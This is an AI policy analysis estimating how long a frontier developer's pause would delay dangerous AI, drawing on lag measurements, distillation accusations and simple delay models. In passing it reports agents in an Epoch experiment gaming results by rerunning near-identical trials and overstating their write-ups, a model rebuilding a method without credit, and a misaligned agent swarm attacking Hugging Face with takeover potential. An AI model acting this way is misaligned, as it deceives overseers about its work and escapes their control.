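The choice of test probably affects the measured gap most. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index, the same model was seven months behind. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* argues for Epoch's index because the Artificial Analysis index is "rather crude", but Epoch's wide margins of error are a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

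Kimi K3's results varied widely between tasks, which a composite score can hide. It came first in a preference-based ranking of front-end code (the part of a website that users see), but scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Some American models scored close to 90%, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports. Tuning to public tests can't fully explain K3's strong results, because it also came a close second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' private test of office work. A leader that fears a rival's automated AI research should care more about mathematics and long research tasks than about web design, and K3 was far behind in mathematics, at least.

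Computing power affects China's lag in particular. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia. Smuggling makes up some of the difference and may have supplied about a third of China's total through 2025, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million top-end chips. Money is also short. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

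Test scores capture only part of this shortage, because running a test takes far fewer chips than keeping thousands of agents at work on AI research. A Chinese developer could match an American model's score and still get much less research out of its own model.

It is hard to tell whether the gaps are widening or closing. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models grew from three months to four, while the UK institute thought the cyber gap was narrowing. One impressive release can reverse the apparent trend, as K3 did. Even if the lag in months stays constant, the difference in capability can grow if progress speeds up. A six-month lag equals 7 points on the index when models improve by 14 points a year, but only 3 when they improve by 6, Epoch AI's figure for models without extended reasoning. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task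 a model could complete, as METR measures it, so a 7-point lead would mean the leader could complete tasks about two and a half times as long.

### Released and unreleased models

All these figures compare released models. The lag inside the companies is the public lag, plus the time the leader takes to release a capability it already has, minus the time the follower takes. If the public lag is six months, and the leader holds its models back for five months and the follower for one, the lag inside the companies is ten months.

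Developers sometimes release a model several months after building it. Epoch AI's table dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to December 20, 2024, and the release of the version Epoch tested to April 16, 2025. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) points out that the rankings that put K3 close to the top left out Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not public at the time. OpenAI revealed a stronger unreleased model only days after launching GPT-6 Astra. The real American lead over China is therefore probably longer than the lead measured from public models, unless Chinese developers hold their own models back for as long.

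Between American companies, correcting for release delays could lengthen or shorten the measured lag. Their public releases are so close together that a difference of a few weeks in how long each company waits to release a model could reverse the order. A company knows its own delay but not its rival's.

Developers' own figures are not enough to establish how far rivals trail. Anthropic calculates an internal version of Epoch's index from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them its own. Few of the results overlap with Epoch's, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the company's method. Most of the tests were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

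*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to show how quickly that uncertainty grows as scores rise. A score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. At the frontier's usual pace of improvement, 4 points is about three and a half months of progress, more than half the usual estimate of China's lag. The index is therefore least precise for the strongest unreleased models, whose lead a decision-maker most needs to know.

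Which lag to use depends on the danger. For loss of control, the lag between internal models matters, because an agent can escape during testing. For misuse by customers, the lag between released models is the better guide.

### Which lag to use

The ranges below are judgements based on these estimates, and the last column allows for unreleased models:

| Rival | Planning range | Central figure | Effect of unreleased models |
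|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest leading American company | 0 to 3 months | 7 weeks | Could reverse the order |
| Other American companies, such as Meta and xAI | 4 to 8 months | Too varied for one figure | Unknown |
| Best open-weight model | 4 to 10 months | 6 months | Probably lengthen the lag |
| Best Chinese developer | 3 to 9 months | 6 months | Probably lengthen the lag |

A leading company deciding alone whether to slow down should plan on a lead of weeks, not the six months by which China trails, unless it has reason to think its American competitors will also slow down. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down together, their nearest rival would be Meta or a Chinese developer. Their joint lead was about four months on the June scores. For the US government, the relevant rival is the best Chinese developer.

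Which end of the range to use should depend on how long the pause would last and how easily it could be reversed. A government that could restart development within weeks can reasonably assume a six-month lead and watch for new Chinese releases. If restarting would take much longer, three months is the safer assumption, because an impressive release like K3 could come before development resumed.

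## How much followers depend on the leader

The lags between leaders' and followers' published scores come from a period when the leaders never stopped for long. When Moonshot AI matched GPT-5.5 Pro in October 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had been public for six months, and several stronger models had come out since. Nobody has yet seen how fast Moonshot, or any other follower, would improve if no better model existed. If followers improve quickly partly because the leader keeps advancing, they would improve more slowly if it stopped.

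The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* applies this reasoning to Kimi K3, which American officials accused Moonshot of building with the help of American models. If the accusation is true, Moonshot needed those models to exist first, and China may be able to follow America closely without being able to take the lead.

A leader helps its followers through its models' outputs, its published methods, its proof that a result is possible, the staff who leave it for rivals, and the investment its success attracts to the whole industry. A pause would cut off only some of this help, and followers would keep everything they had already learned.

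### Training on the leader's outputs

Of the ways followers depend on the leader, distillation has left the most evidence. A follower can train its own model on a stronger model's replies, have the stronger model write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts at those tasks. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that this is attractive because learning from a stronger model costs less than discovery and replaces part of it.

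In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, using almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

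| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

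Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the first three developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts and that they cover different periods.

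OpenAI made its own accusation on February 12, in a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI said these efforts had continued over the past year, while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. On September 8, the National Security Agency and other American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory.

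The accusation about Kimi K3 got the most attention, though officials published little to support it. On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and reports that several researchers also called the claims unjustified.

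The interval was probably longer than Xian suggested. Epoch AI dates Fable 5's release to June 9, five weeks before K3. July 1 may be when the model became widely available, after the US government dropped export controls that, according to Lawfare, had effectively kept everyone from using it. Five weeks is still very little time to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it could be enough to add some of Fable's outputs in the last stages of training. So even if Kratsios is right, Fable probably accounts for only part of K3's ability.

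Moonshot had issued no formal statement by July 24, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter to the senators. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, as the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes. In a 2025 *Nature* paper about its R1 model, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that some web pages in its training data contained text by OpenAI's models. Followers would still have such text if the leader paused.

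The ministry's flat denial is hard to believe. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for their shortage of chips. This is better evidence than the American companies' accusations, since much of it comes from the Chinese organisations themselves.

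It is much harder to say how much distillation speeds followers up. Anthropic says followers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but does not say how large a part. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and if followers owe their progress to distillation, that progress does not show that the controls have failed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

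The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), the total would be about 58 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model, on 15.5 trillion, roughly 270 times as many. But a small amount of the right data can matter a lot. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to teach several much smaller models to reason, so even 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have been useful to it.

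Some people object to calling distillation an attack. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* accepts that some Chinese laboratories abuse their access and that stopping them is important, but expresses concern that the phrase "distillation attacks" will discredit a basic technique that universities and businesses need. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects more strongly in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), a reply to Scott Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally. He expresses sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and has a hard time taking the pejorative "distillation attackers" seriously. He also calls it a natural instinct to want something so important to prosperity shared among all humanity. These objections concern whether followers do anything wrong. Even a follower with every right to learn from the leader's models would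 lose a source of help if the leader stopped making new ones.

A pause in training would weaken distillation only gradually, because the leader's existing models would probably stay on sale. Followers could keep querying them through resellers or buy records of other customers' conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes the purchase of such records as harder to stop than direct extraction. Lawfare regards the records as a by-product of the grey market that sells Chinese customers access to the models.

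During a pause, however, followers would have no new model to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, presumably because it expected to learn things it could not learn from the older models. The rest of the traffic stayed on the older models, which were evidently still worth querying. If the pause were long, existing models would become less useful to followers as they approached the same level.

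### Published methods

Followers could still use the methods the leader had already published, so a pause would deprive them only of the papers the leader would have written next. The harder it is to rediscover a method without the paper, the more they would lose.

Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026, with AI agents in place of researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the improvement from the agents' methods with SDPO's.

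Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore that its method made training much slower. It seems to have done this by reusing older methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. No model matched the original result, even with the paper available.

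The test covered one technique and a handful of models, which is too little to conclude that a follower without the leader's papers would get about 15% as far. The newer models were also more capable in general, so their higher scores may be partly due to that as well as to their knowledge of SDPO, although Owen and Bye think memory explains most of Astra's higher score.

The test's main limitation is that it provides very little evidence about human rivals. Human researchers invented SDPO without a paper to copy, and a follower's staff can argue with colleagues, attend conferences and spend months on a problem. The result would matter more for a follower that had handed most of its research to AI agents. Prime Intellect saw a similar weakness in another experiment without internet access, in which Fable 5, Sol, Kimi K3 and other models produced no fundamentally new method. The ingredients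 that worked all resembled published ones.

The newer models struggled with a technique they knew, which also suggests that a paper alone gives a follower less than one might expect. Turning a paper into a working system takes skill. A follower with that skill gets more from each paper but is also better able to make progress without new ones.

### Proof that a result is possible

A follower can learn a lot from the mere fact that something works. It can drop less promising projects, and it can persist through months of failed experiments because it knows success is possible. This knowledge should matter most to developers with few chips to spare.

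OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but hid its chain of thought and didn't publish enough detail for others to reproduce the model. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. R1's results on mathematics and coding tests were comparable to the full o1's. OpenAI's demonstration may have shown DeepSeek where to put its effort. DeepSeek may also have already been heading that way, or may have learned from o1's visible answers.

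On SCSP's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. This pattern could come from a follower that catches up quickly once the leader has shown what works and falls back when the leader finds something new. It could also come from an able, independent developer with an uneven release schedule. SCSP cautions that test scores don't show how much of China's gains came from its own progress and how much from distillation.

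A pause prevents new demonstrations of what AI can do, but rivals keep what they learned from earlier ones. The leader can also demonstrate a capability without releasing the model, as OpenAI did when it revealed that an unreleased model had proved a Millennium Prize problem. Even announcing a pause could show rivals what is possible. If a company said it was stopping because its next model could automate AI research, every rival would learn that such a model was within reach.

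### Staff and investment

People who move between companies bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and turned it into OpenAI's closest rival. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025 and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. Later that year Tencent made Yao Shunyu, another former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Between American companies, hiring may well matter more than distillation.

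During a pause, departing staff would have less new knowledge to take to rivals, but more staff might leave. Researchers who joined the leader to build the most capable models might go elsewhere to do it, taking everything the leader had learned before the pause. In the worst case, these departures would speed rivals up. A narrow pause with a fixed end would probably cause fewer departures than an open-ended one. Moving capability researchers to alignment work, as Irving proposes, would keep those who were willing to switch.

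A pause by the leader could also either reduce or increase investment in its followers. The leader's success persuades investors that AI is worth funding, and followers benefit without having paid for the early failures. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation hold, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". A pause might make investors doubt that returns will come soon, which would hurt followers too. But investors might equally move their money from the leader to the followers.

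Followers would not feel either effect right away, because they would still have the chips they had already bought. Chinese developers may also have state support, though Artzi thinks it is probably impossible to establish how much. An American company's pause would give a government that wanted to overtake the United States no reason to cut that support. A pause of a few months would therefore do little to slow followers in this way.

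### The case that followers can manage alone

Followers do a great deal of original work. Sequoia Capital, an investor with a stake in the industry, argues that distillation cannot explain all of China's lead in open models. It points to world-class researchers, substantial computing power, strong base models, and software designed together with the hardware that runs it. A base model is what pre-training produces, before a developer refines it for particular kinds of work. The distillation that American companies describe mostly targets that later refinement, in skills such as coding and tool use.

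Followers have also published methods that others use. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, and researchers elsewhere widely adopted it. Shen reports that some experts answered the accusations against Moonshot by pointing to K3's technical innovations. K3's first place in a ranking of front-end code is also evidence that Moonshot did more than imitate, because it is difficult for a model to surpass all the models it learned from by imitation alone.

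Western laboratories sometimes learn from followers too. Sequoia Capital describes how one could lawfully learn from Moonshot's open Kimi models when building its own model, Inkling, whereas the makers of GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use of their outputs. If the American leaders stopped, followers could still learn from one another in this way and build on their own published work, and they would perhaps have a stronger incentive to share it.

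A company would also gain less time by pausing alone because followers have several leaders to learn from. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in late October 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with a score of 166. If Anthropic had stopped that week, a Chinese developer could have sent its prompts to OpenAI's or Google's models. MiniMax needed only a day to redirect much of its traffic from one Claude model to another, and switching to another company's model would probably not take much longer. OpenAI and Google would also have kept publishing papers and showing what was possible.

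### Measuring dependence

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice with the same computing power, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without them. The difference in performance would show how much distillation adds. Repeating the test with older and newer teacher models would show how quickly outputs lose their value, which determines how soon a pause would begin to slow a follower. The test would not measure what followers learn from the leader's papers, demonstrations and staff.

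Another way to measure followers' dependence is to study interruptions of access. If a leader shut out one follower but not another, researchers could compare the two followers' progress before and after. The export controls on Fable 5 came close to such an experiment, but they lasted only weeks, and other strong models remained available. Researchers could also compare how long followers take to match capabilities the leader sells with how long they take to match capabilities it has only announced. If they match both equally fast, access to the leader's outputs probably matters little.

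These measurements would have to distinguish dependence on one company from dependence on all the leaders together. Suppose a Chinese follower moves at a speed of 100 while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all active. If all three stopped, its speed would fall to 60, so its dependence on them together is 40%. If only one stopped, its speed would fall to 95, because the follower could turn to the other two. Its dependence on each company is therefore 5%, and the three shares add up to 15% rather than 40%. The gap would be smaller if one company were far ahead of the rest, or if only one company revealed something useful, such as its models' full reasoning.

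The real figures are unknown, but a planner might roughly assume 0 to 10% for a follower's dependence on any one leading American company, and 20 to 50% for a Chinese follower's dependence on all American developers together. The first range fits a market in which three companies have models of similar strength. The second is wide because there is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale but only poor evidence of how much it adds. If one company stopped alone, its rivals would probably continue at nearly their present speed. Followers abroad would probably slow down noticeably if a government stopped every American developer, though perhaps not in the first few months.

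## Calculating how much time a pause buys

A follower's lag and its dependence on the leader mostly determine what a pause can achieve, but the leader's distance from a dangerous system when it stops also matters. The model below combines these three quantities. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured dependence well or knows at what level of capability a system becomes dangerous.

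### An illustrative model

Suppose the leader stops G months of progress short of a dangerous level, where a month of progress is what a leading developer normally achieves in a month. The follower is L months behind. It keeps its full speed until it reaches the leader's stopping point, because it can still learn from the leader's models and papers. Beyond that point it has no leader to learn from, so it loses a fraction d of its speed.

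If the leader had carried on, it would have reached the dangerous level in G months. If it never resumes, the follower takes L months to draw level and another G/(1 − d) months to cover the remaining distance. The difference is the longest delay the leader can cause:

Longest delay = L + G/(1 − d) − G = L + G·d/(1 − d)

A pause of P months delays the danger by P months or by this limit, whichever is smaller.

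| Lag (L) | Distance to danger (G) | Speed the follower loses (d) | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | None | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 25% | 10 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | 25% | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0 | Any | 6 months |

If the follower loses no speed, the leader gains exactly as much time as the follower lags behind, as people who object to pausing alone usually assume. If the follower loses a quarter of its speed, it needs 16 months to cover the last 12 months of progress, which adds four months. Losing half its speed adds 12 months. The follower's dependence on the leader makes no difference if the leader stops at the edge of danger, because the follower can then learn from the leader all the way there.

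A pause can be longer than the lag and still work, but the leader falls behind for a while. With the figures in the second row of the table and an eight-month pause, the follower draws level in month six and is a month and a half ahead when the leader resumes. The leader, which can now learn from the follower, moves faster and overtakes it in month 14. The leader reaches the dangerous level in month 20, eight months later than it would have without the pause. If the pause lasted more than ten months, the follower would reach that level first.

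A single American company would buy little time by pausing. Its nearest rival is about seven weeks behind and probably gets no more than 10% of its speed from the leader's work. With 12 months to go, stopping permanently would delay the danger by seven weeks to three months. The table assumes that a near-equal rival would lose 25% of its speed, which is optimistic for a market with three leading companies. If the rival lost only 5%, the delay would fall from five months to about a month and a half.

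If every American developer stopped, the nearest follower would be Chinese, about six months behind and perhaps 20 to 50% dependent, so the limit would be nine to 18 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect a domestic slowdown to slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. This supports a d above zero, but not any particular value.

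The follower could also speed up, for example if researchers and investors left the leader to join or fund it. If it became 10% faster, the six-month delay in the first row would shrink to about five months.

Estimates of G are even rougher. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that capability is the dangerous level, three to nine months remained in December. A six-month lag and a 25% loss of speed would then give a limit of seven to nine months.

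### What the model leaves out

The formula includes only one follower. If there are several, the one that would arrive first limits how much time the leader gains, and the others can learn from whichever follower is in front.

Followers also lose speed gradually. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. A follower six months behind a halted leader takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as in the simple model.

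The 12 months is an input to Gan's model rather than a finding. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project and fitted the equations to both. The fit implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, far above the 20 to 50% suggested for Chinese followers. This gap is a reason to suspect that 12 months is too long.

Computing power and AI's own contribution to research matter even more. Gan's model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI speeds up research more as it improves, so the leader covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three.

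Running Gan's equations forward shows that the time a pause buys depends heavily on the follower's own resources. If the leader stops for good at the start, the follower catches up in month 12 and reaches the final level in about month 48, so the pause delays that level by two and a half years. But a follower that has the leader's computing power and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months and reaches the final level in about month 20. The leader then gains less than two months, despite starting with a six-month lead. When research is accelerating, followers can make progress in weeks that once took the leader months.

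The same acceleration can undo much of a pause's delay once the pause ends. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes a rate of growth at which a developer's computing power quadruples during a year's wait. The developer could then follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. But if it went back to using half, it would move faster than originally planned. In Gan's equations, a leader that did this after a year-long pause would finish in about month 23 instead of month 18, a delay of only five months, even with no rival in the race. To keep the time it has gained, a developer must go on restricting its research after the pause.

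An American company that had used up its lead over China could pull ahead again if it kept its advantage in chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because experiments don't all run usefully in parallel, that advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories have equally capable AI.

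Parrack also argues that pacing might slow the leader little or not at all overall, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If careful work avoids such losses, restraint slows the leader less than it appears to, but it also delays a dangerous system by less than planned.

### What partial restraint buys

The model describes a complete stop, while the measures under discussion in late 2026 stop only one activity. Anthropic had put off a pre-training run by six weeks and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Lifland reported the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each would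 achieve:

| Restraint | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days' wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
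| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The six-week delay gains about two days, a twentieth of its length. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a proposal can slow AI only by reducing an input to development, such as computing power or labour, or by making developers use those inputs less efficiently. Postponing one training run does little of either. The staff keep looking for better methods, existing models keep writing code, and the chips reserved for the run can be used for experiments. The developer mainly loses a few weeks of help from the better model that the run would have produced.

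Most research also continues during a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that it carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. However, the delays accumulate because the restriction applies to each successor, and a model that arrives a little late also starts helping to build the next one late. Using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

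Those delays are longer than a single wait but may be much shorter than all the waits combined. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found.

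All these estimates are uncertain. Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate for the postponed run is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's, because both sets come from the same model. If only one company waits, its nearest rival's progress still limits the delay.

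Limiting research directly gains more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid acceleration of AI progress by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for this research, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. They still think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

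Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might use only models at least nine months old for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap on AI R&D compute would be slightly better than this kind of rule, and that combining the two would be ideal. A cap slows research immediately, while an age limit has little effect until models start improving quickly. The limit then becomes much stricter, because a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest one.

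### Whether the time would be enough

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk rests on his view that researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He therefore assumes that much of what researchers learn from these models will still apply to more dangerous ones. He also assumes that the danger depends heavily on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small.

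The AI Futures Project does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland says this view accounts for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, plans the group considers vague. On this view, researchers could learn a lot from current models and still be unable to tell whether their methods would work on systems much more capable than people. AI assistants would not necessarily solve this problem, because researchers would have to know whether to trust the assistants' work.

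The two sides also set different standards. A year could greatly reduce the risk and still leave it far too high for anyone who insists on high confidence. The AI Futures Project's own worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed, and at about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan matches that reduction to a one-year pause. Applying the same equations to longer pauses gives the following figures, with a second column for safety research that is half as productive:

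| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe | With half as much progress on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% |
| 4 years | 5% | 20% |

These figures assume that development resumes at its original speed after the pause and that each further year of safety work reduces the remaining danger by the same proportion. Neither assumption is certain, and the starting figure of 75% is a judgement that many people would reject. Still, the table shows how both sides could be right. From this very pessimistic starting point, two years reduce the risk by more than three-quarters, as Amodei's claim suggests, but reducing it to a few percent takes four years or more, which fits the AI Futures Project's view.

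Most of the disagreement is therefore about how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that in terms of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how a plan can fail if the research is less productive than expected. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and a rival needs another 12 to catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer can't meet both the safety standard and the deadline, however it divides its computing power. It also has to commit to a plan before it knows how productive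 the research will be.

Some of the benefit doesn't require a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without postponing any new capability. By the estimates in the table above, a two-month delay, about what one company could gain by stopping alone, would cut it only to about 69%. A leader with very close rivals might therefore do more good by moving computing power to safety research than by pausing. It would do still more if it shared the results, because research kept inside the company doesn't make its rivals' systems safer.

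Extra months can also help people find out how dangerous the systems are. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, separates the ability to develop AI safely from the ability to track and forecast the risk. A few months are unlikely to be enough to work out how to align superintelligent AI, but they might be enough to finish a slow laboratory trial or investigate an incident. The results would help a developer decide whether it needed more time.

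Amodei's proposals fall well short of a year, as Gould and Bostock point out. If delays stayed roughly proportional to waiting periods, postponing superintelligence by one year would take a wait of about six months. Stopping every American developer might gain the nine to 18 months calculated earlier, which is close to the lower end of what Amodei wants but far short of the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

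## Choosing whether to slow now or later

If a leader slows down alone now, it has less of its lead left for slowing down later. If a company six months ahead stops for three months and its rival keeps going, only three months of the lead remain, and a second stop of the same length uses up the rest. A developer with far more chips than its rivals may build a new lead afterwards, but it can't be sure of having one when its models become really dangerous. This is why some people who oppose a pause today say they would support one later.

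### The case for saving the lead

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, set out this reasoning in 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI. Stein-Perlman distinguished the total time before dangerous systems arrive from "crunch time", the final period when developers are close to building them. A slowdown can lengthen the total time but shorten crunch time, for example if progress catches up with its old trend once the slowdown ends.

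| Who slows down, and when | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One careful leading company, now | Bad | It delays danger only slightly and drops too far back to slow the frontier later, so less careful developers build the critical systems |
| All the leading companies, now | Bad | They use up their joint lead, and slowing down again later would let others overtake them |
| All the leading companies, in crunch time | Great | They delay danger and lengthen the period that matters most |

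The two unfavourable verdicts apply to slowdowns that leave other developers free to continue, but Stein-Perlman thought a strong global treaty would be great. The verdicts also rest on the judgement that in 2023 the leading companies happened to be relatively careful and crunch time had not begun. Stein-Perlman expected to see crunch time coming about a year ahead. Anyone who thinks it has since begun can accept the comparison and still want the companies to slow down now.

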